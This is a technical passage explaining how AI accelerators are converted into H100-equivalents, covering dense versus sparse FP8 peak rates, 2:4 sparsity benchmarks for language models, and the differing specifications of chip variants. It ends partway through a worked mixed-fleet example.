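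Trainium3's advertised figure needs no correction for sparsity. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) advertises 2.52 petaFLOP/s of FP8 without mentioning sparsity. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 2.517 petaFLOP/s in MXFP8, 0.671 in dense 16-bit formats and 2.517 in sparse 16-bit formats. The advertised figure is therefore the ordinary 8-bit rate, although it happens to match the sparse 16-bit rate, which is 3.75 times the dense 16-bit rate.

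Google's TPU figures are dense too, as a calculation for the TPU v5e shows. The chip has four matrix units, each a grid of 128 × 128 multipliers, and runs at about 1.5 GHz. At two operations per multiply-accumulate, 4 × 16,384 × 2 × 1.5 billion comes to 197 trillion FLOP/s. This matches the BF16 peak that Google publishes, so the published figure includes no sparsity factor. Some TPUs contain units called SparseCores, but these speed up lookups in large tables and do not raise the peak rate of matrix multiplication.

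| Chip | Sparse 8-bit rate (petaFLOP/s) | Ratio | Dense 8-bit rate (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 3.96 | 2 | 1.98 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (GB200) | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.23 | 2 | 2.61 |
| AMD MI355X | 10.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 5.2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | not listed | – | 2.52 |

Footnotes can also be wrong. NVIDIA lists the DGX GB300, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, at 720 petaFLOP/s of FP8 with the footnote "Without sparsity", which would be 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU. But in its description of the chip, NVIDIA gives 5 dense and 10 sparse. In a separate post, NVIDIA says the chip's dense 4-bit rate is 15 petaFLOP/s, three times its FP8 rate, which also implies 5. The footnote is almost certainly a mistake, and the rack's dense rate is 360 petaFLOP/s. An analyst who trusted the footnote would count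 each rack as 364 H100-equivalents instead of 182.

Journalists' tables sometimes mix dense and sparse rates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 4.5 petaFLOP/s of FP8 for Blackwell and 10 for Blackwell Ultra. The first figure is dense and the second is sparse, so FP8 speed appears to have more than doubled between the two chips, when it hardly changed.

### Why halving fails for newer 4-bit figures

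The sparse NVFP4 rate is exactly twice the dense rate for the original Blackwell, but not for the next two chips. For a rack of 72 original Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA lists 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 720 dense, or 20 and 10 per GPU.

| Chip | Sparse NVFP4 (petaFLOP/s) | Dense NVFP4 (petaFLOP/s) | Ratio | Dense FP8 (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 20 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 20 | 15 | 1.33 | 5 |
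| Rubin | 50 | 35 | 1.43 | 17.5 |

With Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA raised the dense 4-bit rate by 50% but left the sparse rate unchanged. NVIDIA lists a sparse rate of 144 petaFLOP/s for both of its eight-GPU boards, the older HGX B200 and the newer HGX B300, but their dense rates are 72 and 108 petaFLOP/s. Someone comparing only the sparse rates would see no improvement.

Blackwell Ultra's dense rate is 15 petaFLOP/s and NVIDIA's sparse figure is 20, so halving the sparse rate gives 10, a third below the true dense rate. Doubling the dense rate gives 30, which is also wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, written at the chip's launch, lists 15 dense and 30 sparse, probably because the ratio had always been two before.

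Only the stated dense FP8 rate is safe to use, because calculating it from the 4-bit rate is also unreliable. Dividing the sparse 4-bit rate by four is correct for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, but for Rubin it gives 12.5 petaFLOP/s instead of 17.5. Halving the dense 4-bit rate is correct for Blackwell and Rubin, but for Blackwell Ultra it gives 7.5 petaFLOP/s instead of 5.

For Rubin, NVIDIA labels the two 4-bit rates "NVFP4 Inference" and "NVFP4 Training", and says only in the footnotes that the first is sparse and the second is dense. The labels reflect how NVIDIA expects customers to use sparsity. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Rubin's "adaptive sparsity" still uses a 2:4 format, but the chip skips near-zero values as well as exact zeros. Operators turn it on with a setting in their inference software, and NVIDIA says most models need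 no retraining. Skipping near-zero values changes the result slightly, so the sparse and dense rates still describe different calculations.

The sparse figure also exaggerates Rubin's lead over earlier chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* describes Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s for inference as five times Blackwell's performance. That compares Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense rate of 10 petaFLOP/s. Rubin is 2.5 times as fast if both rates are sparse and 3.5 times as fast if both are dense.

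### Exaflops and zettaflops

These differences are hardest to spot in headline figures for whole systems, which often combine the shortest number format with sparsity. An exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s, and a zettaFLOP/s is 1,000 exaFLOP/s.

| System | Advertised | Basis | Dense 8-bit rate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 H100s | 1 exaFLOP/s | sparse FP8 | 0.51 exaFLOP/s | 256 |
| DGX B300, 8 GPUs | 72 petaFLOP/s | sparse FP8 | 36 petaFLOP/s | 18 |
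| 100-megawatt site, 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 2 zettaFLOP/s | sparse NVFP4 | 0.7 zettaFLOP/s | about 354,000 |

NVIDIA advertised the first system in 2022 as providing "an incredible one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute". The wording is accurate, but the figure is easy to confuse with the exaflops of traditional supercomputing, which refer to 64-bit arithmetic. At 64-bit precision, the same 256 chips peak at about 17 petaFLOP/s, about 1/59 of the advertised figure.

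On the first page of the DGX B300 datasheet, NVIDIA lists "72 petaFLOPS of training performance". According to a footnote on a later page, this FP8 rate is sparse and the dense rate is half as high. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains why sparsity is especially hard to use in training. The hardware needs the zeros to follow the 2:4 pattern along the direction in which it adds up products, but the backward pass swaps the weight matrix's rows and columns, which can break the pattern. For example, if each row of a 4 × 4 block keeps only its first two weights, then after the swap two rows contain four non-zero weights and the other two contain none. For most training runs, 36 petaFLOP/s is therefore the more realistic upper limit.

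The 2 zettaFLOP/s for the Rubin site is 2.9 times its dense 8-bit rate because it includes the gains from both 4-bit arithmetic and sparsity. NVIDIA lists the dense FP8 rate as 700 exaFLOP/s two rows further down the same table. Dividing the 2 zettaFLOP/s by the H100's dense FP8 rate would give the site about a million H100-equivalents instead of 354,000.

The same arithmetic applies to government projects. NVIDIA describes a planned site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs as the world's first national AI infrastructure. Those chips would total nearly 1.4 zettaFLOP/s at the sparse 4-bit rate, but only 0.48 zettaFLOP/s at the dense 8-bit rate, or about 243,000 H100-equivalents.

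## Do language models run faster with sparsity in practice?

Language models pruned to the 2:4 pattern can run faster, but not by the factor of two that the sparse rate suggests. In most published tests, whole models run 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast after pruning. Pruning also usually reduces accuracy unless the developer retrains the model.

### The case for 2:4 sparsity

NVIDIA's own tests produced the most favourable results. Mishra and colleagues trained each network normally, pruned it once, and then repeated the whole training with the pruned weights held at zero. ResNet-50, an image classifier, got 76.1% of test images right before pruning and 76.2% after retraining. BERT Large scored 91.9 on answering questions about a text both before pruning and after retraining. MobileNet v2, a much smaller image classifier, fell from 71.6% to 69.6%, but it recovered fully when the researchers first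 reordered the columns of weights so that fewer large weights were in the same group of four.

Sparsity also made the largest INT8 matrix multiplications on an A100 run nearly twice as fast, close to the advertised speedup. Smaller multiplications gained less.

This recipe doubles the amount of training. For BERT, Mishra and colleagues had to repeat the long first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of general text, because the second stage used too little data to recover the lost accuracy. Developers now train language models on trillions of tokens, and few would want to do that twice, so researchers have looked for methods that need less training.

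### Pruning large models without retraining

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) pruned a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single A100. The method goes through each matrix column by column. Whenever it sets a weight to zero, it adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output on sample text as close as possible to the original. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster method called Wanda. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged.

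There are six ways to keep two weights out of four. *MaskLLM* (2024) describes a method that learns which of the six works best for each group, without changing the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the learning took 1,280 GPU-hours on A100s.

| Method | Model | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, 2:4 | Speedup of whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 17.18 | – |
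| SparseGPT | OPT-175B | 8.35 | 8.74 | – |
| Wanda | LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 11.53 | 1.24 |
| Wanda | LLaMA-2 70B | 3.12 | 5.16 | – |
| MaskLLM | LLaMA-2 7B | 5.12 | 6.72 | 1.36–1.41 |
| MaskLLM | LLaMA-2 13B | 4.57 | 5.85 | 1.50–1.57 |
| MaskLLM | Llama-3 8B | 5.76 | 8.50 | – |

Lower perplexity is better. The speedups were measured on the A6000, a workstation GPU of the A100's generation. Frantar and Alistarh timed only individual layers, which ran 1.54 to 1.79 times as fast with sparsity, and expected a somewhat smaller gain for a whole model.

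Sparsity tends to hurt large models less than small ones. It raised OPT-175B's perplexity by only 5%, but that result may not carry over to newer models, since LLaMA-2 70B's rose by 65%. One possible reason is that Meta trained LLaMA-2 on far more text per weight, which left fewer weights that could be removed without harm. Mishra and colleagues had already listed the effect of sparsity on networks trained to the limit of their capacity as an open question.

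A smaller dense model is often a better choice than a larger pruned one. On seven language tests, a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion weights averaged 55.0% after pruning with Wanda, while the unpruned 7-billion-weight version averaged 59.7%. The two do a similar amount of arithmetic per token, and the smaller one needs no sparsity hardware. This weakens the argument for counting skipped operations, because that argument depends on the pruned model being a fair substitute for the original.

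Later one-shot methods have closed little of the gap. *OPTIMA* (2025) reports an average improvement over the methods it builds on of 0.56 percentage points at 2:4. Learned patterns do better when a model is used for only one task. In *MaskLLM*, patterns tuned separately for each type of text gave a 2-billion-weight model an average perplexity of 7.39, compared with 7.42 for the dense version.

### Combining sparsity with FP8

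The speedup relevant to an 8-bit measure is the one sparsity adds to a model already running in FP8. Advertised results often combine it with the gain from switching to FP8. Red Hat (2024) reported that Sparse Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B retrained for 2:4 sparsity, responded 1.7 times as fast on an H100 and handled 1.5 times as many queries per second, but both figures include the FP8 gain. The software company Neural Magic reported separate figures for matrix multiplication alone. FP8 was up to 1.9 times as fast as a basic BF16 version, and FP8 with sparsity was up to 2.5 times as fast, so sparsity contributed a factor of roughly 1.3.

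*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) tested the same model in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The test covers both phases of inference: prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and decoding, in which it generates its answer one token at a time.

| On one H100 | Dense BF16 | 2:4 BF16 | Dense FP8 | 2:4 FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second | 41,400 | 40,700 | 58,900 | 74,600 |
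| Decoding one request, tokens per second | 136 | 115 | 198 | 234 |
| Decoding 64 requests, tokens per second | 6,424 | 6,477 | 8,556 | 9,914 |
| Weights in memory, GiB | 15.0 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

In FP8, sparsity made prefill 27% faster and decoding 16% to 18% faster. The gain disappeared when Qin ran the same pruned weights with dense code, so it came from the sparse hardware mode. In BF16, sparsity did not speed up prefill and slowed decoding of a single request.

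These gains depend on retraining. Qin also compared several versions of the model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, all in FP8:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens (Sparse Llama) | 8.19 | 63.2% |

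The last two versions have almost the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems as the other. They also differ in their training data, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap. Still, many pruning studies evaluate models mainly by perplexity, which can miss a large loss in reasoning. Sparse Llama matches the dense model on GSM8K, but its perplexity remains 29% higher, so it isn't clearly as good as the original.

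*SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) avoided retraining by pruning less. It applied 2:4 sparsity to half of each matrix in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and left the other half dense. Qwen3-32B averaged 71.7 on four tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions before pruning. Full 2:4 pruning of these blocks with SparseGPT reduced the average to 60.3, but the half-sparse version scored 70.8. Decoding in FP8 on a B200, a Blackwell GPU, became up to 1.2 times as fast.

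Sparse models have improved more in quality than in speed. In 2023, pruning LLaMA-7B with Wanda made it 1.24 times as fast but doubled its perplexity. By 2026, developers could get a similar speedup on top of FP8 with a much smaller loss of quality, by retraining the model or pruning only part of it.

### Sparsity or fewer bits?

Developers can also speed up a model by switching to a shorter number format, which in theory doubles the speed, as sparsity does. In Qin's tests, this worked better than sparsity wherever the chip supported a lower precision. On an H100, 16-bit layers with 2:4 sparsity ran at 74% of the speed of dense FP8 layers and had errors at least five times as large.

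Pruning deletes half of the weights, while rounding changes every weight slightly. If the weights follow a bell curve, deleting the two smallest in each group of four causes an error of about 36%, however precisely the chip stores the other two. Rounding all the weights to INT8 causes an error of 0.6%.

The H100 has no 4-bit matrix arithmetic, so sparsity is the only one of the two options for speeding up a model that already runs in FP8. Blackwell chips do have 4-bit arithmetic, and on one of them, the RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPU, sparse FP8 layers ran at only 66% of the speed of dense NVFP4 layers and were less accurate. Lee and colleagues measured their 1.2-times gain against dense FP8, so dense 4-bit arithmetic might have been faster. The sparse 8-bit rate on Blackwell may therefore describe a mode that few developers have reason to use.

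Adding sparsity to NVFP4 made layers 1.4 times as fast in Qin's tests. But Blackwell's 4-bit sparse mode keeps or drops weights in adjacent pairs, two pairs out of every four, which removes more useful weights than choosing them individually. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, the 4-bit sparse model solved 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the dense model.

### Why the speedup falls short of two

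Part of the shortfall arises within the sparse layers themselves. Adding 2:4 sparsity to FP8 made large layers 1.42 times as fast on the H100, 1.33 times on the RTX PRO 6000 and 1.65 times on the L40S, an older data-centre GPU. Several causes contribute:

- **Small matrices.** Sparse code has fixed costs that only a large multiplication can spread out. On a B200, Lee and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2 with many tokens at once, but with few tokens the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one.
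- **Index overhead.** Because the chip also needs the positions of the kept weights, four FP8 weights shrink only from 32 bits to 20, so a chip that spends its time reading weights from memory can speed up by at most 1.6 times. The inputs and outputs don't shrink at all.
- **Clock speed.** In sparse mode, the multipliers stay just as busy and the chip must also select the matching inputs. It could therefore reach its power limit sooner and slow down, but it is unclear how much this matters.

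The rest of the shortfall comes from work that stays dense. The attention calculation multiplies activations by one another, so it has no weights to prune, and steps such as normalisation aren't matrix multiplications. According to *OPTIMA*, many developers also prune only the feed-forward blocks.

Suppose a model takes 100 milliseconds to process a prompt and spends 70 of them in layers that sparsity makes 1.6 times as fast. Those layers now take 70 ÷ 1.6 = 43.75 milliseconds. The other 30 milliseconds don't change, so the total is 73.75 milliseconds and the model runs 1.36 times as fast. Even if the sparse layers sped up by the full factor of two, the total would be 65 milliseconds and the model would run 1.54 times as fast.

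Measured results fit this arithmetic. If Qin's layers also ran 1.42 times as fast inside vLLM, an overall speedup of 1.27 times implies that they took up about 70% of prefill time. For LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues measured a drop in latency from 312 to 251 milliseconds. Their layers ran 1.6 times as fast, which implies that those layers took up only about half of the time.

### Sparse activations and sparse training

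Some networks produce zeros without any pruning. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose feed-forward blocks apply squared ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and squares the rest. After training, 84% to 98% of the resulting activations were zero, so forcing them into the 2:4 pattern discarded only about 1% of the non-zero values.

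Sparsity in a model's activations is a stronger reason to count the sparse rate, because the chip skips multiplications by zero that were already part of the model. In a test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, the sparse version ended training with a perplexity of 2.652, against 2.651 for the dense one. The sparsity in that test was simulated, and the sparse code was timed separately. Sparse FP8 multiplications ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as dense ones on an H100, but a whole feed-forward block ran at most 1.3 times as fast, because its first multiplication has dense inputs. The method also requires an activation function that often produces exact zeros, and SwiGLU, which many language models use, almost never does.

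In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, another group at Meta (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) used sparsity in a model's initial training, then switched to ordinary dense steps towards the end. They combined 2:4 weights with activations in a format called Venom, which drops most columns of a matrix before applying the 2:4 pattern to the rest. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights matched their dense counterparts on six tests, with average scores of 0.527 for both small models and 0.652 against 0.651 for the large ones.

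The speed gains are less certain. Madhyastha and colleagues estimated overall speedups of 1.35 and 1.39 from timings of individual multiplications, not full training runs. The second estimate doesn't fit the schedule they describe for the larger model, which has 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the run would be only 48 ÷ 38 = 1.26 times as fast as 48,000 dense steps. Most of the estimated gain comes from dropping whole columns, which makes multiplications about six times as fast, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 times for 2:4 sparsity alone.

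Software can also skip zeros without the 2:4 hardware. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents custom code that skips zeros anywhere in the activations, in both training and inference. A chip's advertised sparse rate is a poor predictor of these speedups.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 don't use the sparse rate, even though they are also called "sparse" models. In a layer with 64 experts that sends each token to four of them, the model does a sixteenth of the arithmetic it would do if it sent every token to all 64. The software skips the other 60 experts and runs the chosen four as ordinary dense matrix multiplications, so the chip's dense peak applies.

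No datasheet counts unused experts as completed work, which would multiply the chip's rate by 16. A developer can still prune the weights inside each expert to the 2:4 pattern, as Madhyastha and colleagues point out. The benefit may be smaller, though, because each expert processes only some of the tokens, and sparse code gains least on small matrices. With 1,024 tokens and 64 experts, each expert receives only 64 tokens on average.

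### Use in production

Public evidence suggests that few developers use 2:4 sparsity for language models. According to Qin, vLLM and LLM Compressor, a related tool for shrinking models, removed support for it in 2026 because it had few users. Newer versions of vLLM lack the sparse mode that produced the 27% gain on the H100. Companies may still use 2:4 sparsity in their own software, which they rarely describe in public. Lee and colleagues cite one application in search engines.

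NVIDIA has included sparse matrix units in every generation since the A100, and AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA chips also support the 2:4 pattern. NVIDIA says Rubin's adaptive sparsity works without retraining on most models. If so, it would remove the biggest obstacle to wider use.

### When to count the sparse rate

The sparse peak is the right ceiling for a workload whose matrices already fit the 2:4 pattern. An engineer who measures the utilisation of a 2:4 model and counts the skipped operations as work done should divide by the sparse peak, because dividing by the dense peak could give more than 100%. A measured gain is more useful for estimating how much a group of chips can produce. A company that runs only Sparse Llama in FP8 on H100s could reasonably add 27% to its dense capacity for reading prompts, not the 100% that the sparse peak implies.

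Using the sparse rate to calculate H100-equivalents would make sense only if most of the chips being compared ran sparse models, and an analyst would then have to use it for the H100 as well. AMD's MI300X would still count as 1.3 H100-equivalents, because sparsity doubles the peak of both chips. Amazon's Trainium2 would rise from 0.66 to 1.31, because sparsity quadruples its peak. Chips without sparsity hardware would count as half as many H100-equivalents as they do at the dense rate.

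## How is a chip converted into H100-equivalents?

The conversion needs two inputs, the number of chips and each chip's dense 8-bit peak:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × dense 8-bit peak ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

To convert a chip, an analyst divides its peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100 SXM's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so each H100 SXM counts as one. Google's TPU v7, also called TPU7x or Ironwood, peaks at 4,614 trillion operations per second. That is 2.33 times the H100 SXM's rate, so a million TPU v7s equal 2.33 million H100-equivalents. If a fleet contains several kinds of chip, the analyst converts each kind separately and adds the results.

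Epoch AI says it chose the H100 as the reference because people find a familiar chip easier to picture than a total number of operations per second (4.6 × 10²¹ for a million TPU v7s), and because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Another chip would work equally well. If analysts counted in Blackwell GPUs instead, every total would shrink by a factor of about 2.5, but the ratio between any two fleets would stay the same. The unit also won't change when customers stop buying H100s, because it depends only on the chip's published specification.

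### Ratios for common chips

Finding the right rate takes more work than the division. Epoch AI fills in its database of over 180 AI chips from hardware datasheets, but some fields are empty. A missing 8-bit rate can mean that the chip has no 8-bit hardware or that nobody has published the figure, and the two cases need different treatment.

For most large chip families, the maker publishes a usable rate. NVIDIA (2026) gives one for each GPU in a GB200 rack, and AWS gives rates for its Trainium chips. Google's rates appear in two Google Cloud documentation pages, *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and *TPU v3*. The rates below for Huawei's chips and two of NVIDIA's come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates each chip designer's sales and computing capacity.

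| Chip | Format | Dense rate used (trillions per second) | H100-equivalents | Source of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | INT8 | 624 | 0.32 | Epoch AI |
| NVIDIA H20 | 8-bit | 296 | 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| NVIDIA H200 | FP8 | 1,979 | 1.00 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GB200, per GPU | FP8 | 5,000 | 2.53 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GB300, per GPU | FP8 | 5,000 | 2.53 | NVIDIA |
| Google TPU v3 | BF16 | 123 | 0.062 | Google Cloud |
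| Google TPU v7 | FP8 | 4,614 | 2.33 | Google Cloud |
| Amazon Trainium2 | FP8 | 1,299 | 0.66 | AWS |
| Amazon Trainium3 | FP8 | 2,517 | 1.27 | AWS |
| AMD MI300X | FP8 | 2,615 | 1.32 | AMD |
| AMD MI355X | FP8 | 5,000 | 2.53 | AMD |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | INT8 | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | INT8, assumed | 1,560–1,600 | 0.79–0.81 | Epoch AI |

Several of these rates can be checked against other rates. The A100's 624 trillion is exactly twice the 312 trillion that NVIDIA advertises for 16-bit formats. The engineering reference table *Hardware Assumptions and Units* gives the MI300X a dense 16-bit rate of about 1,307 trillion, half of AMD's FP8 figure. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the GB300's FP8 rate as unchanged from the GB200's.

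NVIDIA and AMD round the rates of their newest chips, so the third digit of a ratio often means little. A ratio of 2.53, for example, is no more accurate than 2.5. For large fleets, using the full rate is still better than using the rounded ratio. A million A100s come to 315,000 H100-equivalents with the full rate, but 320,000 with the rounded ratio of 0.32.

### Versions of the same chip

A name such as "H100" covers several products with different peak rates. For the PCIe version, a card for ordinary server slots, NVIDIA lists a sparse FP8 rate of 3,026 trillion FLOP/s, so the dense rate is 1,513 trillion.

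| Version | Dense 8-bit peak (trillions per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H100 PCIe | 1,513 | 0.76 |
| H100 NVL, one card | 1,671 | 0.84 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H800 SXM | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 |

A company with 10,000 H100 PCIe cards has about 7,600 H100-equivalents. An analyst who knows only that the company owns "10,000 H100s" would probably assume the SXM version and overstate its capacity by 31%.

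The NVL's specifications are easy to misread because NVIDIA sold the cards in pairs. In its July 2023 datasheet, NVIDIA lists a sparse FP8 rate of 7,916 trillion FLOP/s and explains only in a footnote that this preliminary figure is for two cards joined by a bridge. The listed memory of 188 gigabytes, more than twice that of the SXM version, is also a clue that the figures cover two cards. Halving the rate for sparsity gives 3,958 trillion, or 2.00 H100-equivalents, for the pair, and halving it again gives 1.00 for one card. This is higher than the 0.84 in the table because NVIDIA later lowered the specification.

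The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and 43% more memory bandwidth. The memory differences don't affect the conversion, so Epoch AI can group the two chips together without changing their 8-bit total. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China under US export limits, is only 0.15 H100-equivalents. That is less than half the A100's 8-bit peak, even though the H20 belongs to a newer generation.

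The conversion also depends on the version of Blackwell. The GPUs on the eight-GPU HGX B200 board have a dense FP8 rate of 4,500 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.27 H100-equivalents, compared with 2.53 for those in GB200 racks. Epoch AI finds that racks of 72 GPUs are by far the most common way to buy Blackwell, and uses the rack versions' specifications throughout. For a company that bought only HGX B200s, those specifications would overstate capacity by 11%.

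For NVIDIA's sales as a whole, the error is probably smaller, because an error in the number of chips partly offsets it. Epoch AI estimates that number by dividing NVIDIA's revenue by an average price. The HGX version is slightly cheaper as well as slower, so if NVIDIA sold more HGX chips than Epoch AI assumes, the true number of chips would be higher and their average capacity lower.

### Chips whose FP8 and INT8 rates differ

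On the H100 and the original Blackwell, FP8 and INT8 run at the same speed, so an analyst can use either. The choice matters on Blackwell Ultra, which is much slower at INT8. NVIDIA lists 720 quadrillion sparse INT8 operations per second for a GB200 rack, which uses the original Blackwell, but only 24 quadrillion for a GB300 rack, which has the same number of Blackwell Ultra GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA gave up INT8 and 64-bit performance for faster 4-bit arithmetic.

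The choice of format changes the GB300's ratio by a factor of 30:

- In FP8, each GPU has a dense rate of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.53 H100-equivalents.
- In INT8, a rack has 24 quadrillion OP/s sparse, or 12 dense. Divided among 72 GPUs, that is 167 trillion OP/s each, or 0.08 H100-equivalents.

An analyst might pick INT8 as the common format because the A100 and the Ascend 910B support it. The GB300 would then appear about a quarter as fast as the A100, which NVIDIA released five years earlier.

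Some of Google's chips have the opposite pattern and are probably faster in INT8 than in FP8. Google Cloud gives the TPU v6e the same rate in BF16 and FP8, 918 trillion FLOP/s. But StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* lists 1,836 trillion for the same chip, in a table that combines INT8 and FP8. Probably only INT8 runs at the doubled rate, in which case the TPU v6e counts as 0.93 H100-equivalents in INT8 and 0.46 in FP8. The same two sources imply 0.46 and 0.23 for the TPU v5p.

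Epoch AI defines the unit by "FP8 or INT8" but doesn't say which to use when the two rates differ. According to its description of the Huawei estimates, it uses a chip's highest rate in any format of eight or more bits, which excludes the 4-bit rates of newer chips. By this rule, a GB300 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents and a TPU v6e as 0.93.

Because INT8 works poorly for training, an analyst studying training could count only FP8 and use the 16-bit rate for chips without it. The A100 would then drop from 0.32 to 0.16 H100-equivalents and the TPU v6e from 0.93 to 0.46, while the GB300 would stay at 2.53.

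### Chips without 8-bit hardware

Google lists no 8-bit rate for the TPU v3, an older chip with a 16-bit (BF16) peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s. The conversion uses the 16-bit rate unchanged, so one chip counts as 123 ÷ 1,979 = 0.062 H100-equivalents. Leaving the chip out would count its capacity as zero, and doubling its 16-bit rate would assume hardware that it doesn't have. A full TPU v3 Pod of 1,024 connected chips amounts to about 64 H100-equivalents.

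This compares the TPU v3's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, which reflects what would happen if both chips had to run the same 8-bit model. The TPU v3 would have to convert the numbers to a longer format and multiply them at its usual speed, while the H100 would run at its full FP8 rate. For a model that needs 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the H100 would run at half that rate, so the TPU v3 would count as twice as many H100-equivalents, about 0.12.

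### Missing and conflicting specifications

For some chips made for or in China, the 8-bit rate has to be calculated from other figures, such as Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls. TPP is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Epoch AI quotes a TPP of 2,368 for the H20, from a report by the investment research firm Bernstein. Dividing this by eight gives an 8-bit rate of 296 trillion operations per second.

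This shortcut works only if the chip reaches its highest TPP in an 8-bit format, because the export rules use the highest value across all formats. The TPU v3's TPP of 1,968 comes from its 16-bit rate of 123 trillion operations per second (123 × 16). Dividing that TPP by eight would give 246 trillion operations per second, twice the chip's real peak. Blackwell Ultra reaches its highest TPP in 4-bit arithmetic, so its result would also be too high.

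Analysts most often quote 320 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats for Huawei's Ascend 910B, but the published figures for its subvariants range from 280 to 400 trillion. The INT8 rates are twice as high, 560 to 800 trillion operations per second, which gives 0.28 to 0.40 H100-equivalents. Bernstein's TPP of 5,120 for the chip corresponds to 640 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is twice the usual 16-bit figure and so agrees with it. But the two figures may come from the same source, so their agreement doesn't rule out the rest of the range.

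The 16-bit specifications for the newer Ascend 910C are much closer together, at 780 to 800 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found no published INT8 rate, so it assumes that the chip, like the 910B, is twice as fast in INT8 as in 16-bit. Doubling the 16-bit figures gives 1,560 to 1,600 trillion, or 0.79 to 0.81 H100-equivalents.

That narrow range reflects only the disagreement about the 16-bit rate. The larger uncertainty is whether the 910C is twice as fast in INT8 as in 16-bit formats. If it were no faster, it would be worth only about 0.40 H100-equivalents. The assumption of doubling is reasonable, since the previous chip in the series doubles its rate in INT8 and most AI chips speed up about as much when the bit length is halved. A new chip can lose INT8 speed that its predecessor had, as Blackwell Ultra did, but in that case NVIDIA kept a fast FP8 mode to replace it.

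The evidence is weaker still for the Siyuan 590, from the Beijing chip designer Cambricon. Reports about it lead to four different ratios:

| Reported figure | Implied 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| "Roughly 80%" of an A100 | 499 | 0.25 |
| INT8 rate of 512 trillion | 512 | 0.26 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 562 | 0.28 |
| FP16 rate of 345 trillion, doubled | 690 | 0.35 |

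Epoch AI uses the INT8 figure of 512 trillion, the only one given directly for 8-bit precision. The FP16 figure apparently comes from a slide in a talk by one of Cambricon's founders. If that figure is right and the chip runs twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16, Epoch AI's ratio is about a quarter too low.

### Converting a mixed fleet

Suppose a Chinese cloud company owns 75,000 AI chips of five kinds. It bought A100s and H800s before the US restricted their export, then H20s, and is now adding Huawei's Ascends. Each row of the table gives the number of chips times the chip's 8-bit peak, divided by 1,979, the H100's peak. For the Ascends, the table gives two results, one using the lowest specification and one using the highest.

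| Chip | Number | Dense 8-bit peak (trillions per second) | H100-equivalents, low | H100-equivalents, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 624 | 3,153 | 3,153 |
| H800 SXM | 5,000 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 296 | 4,487 | 4,487 |
| Ascend 910B | 20,000 | 560–800 | 5,659 | 8,085 |
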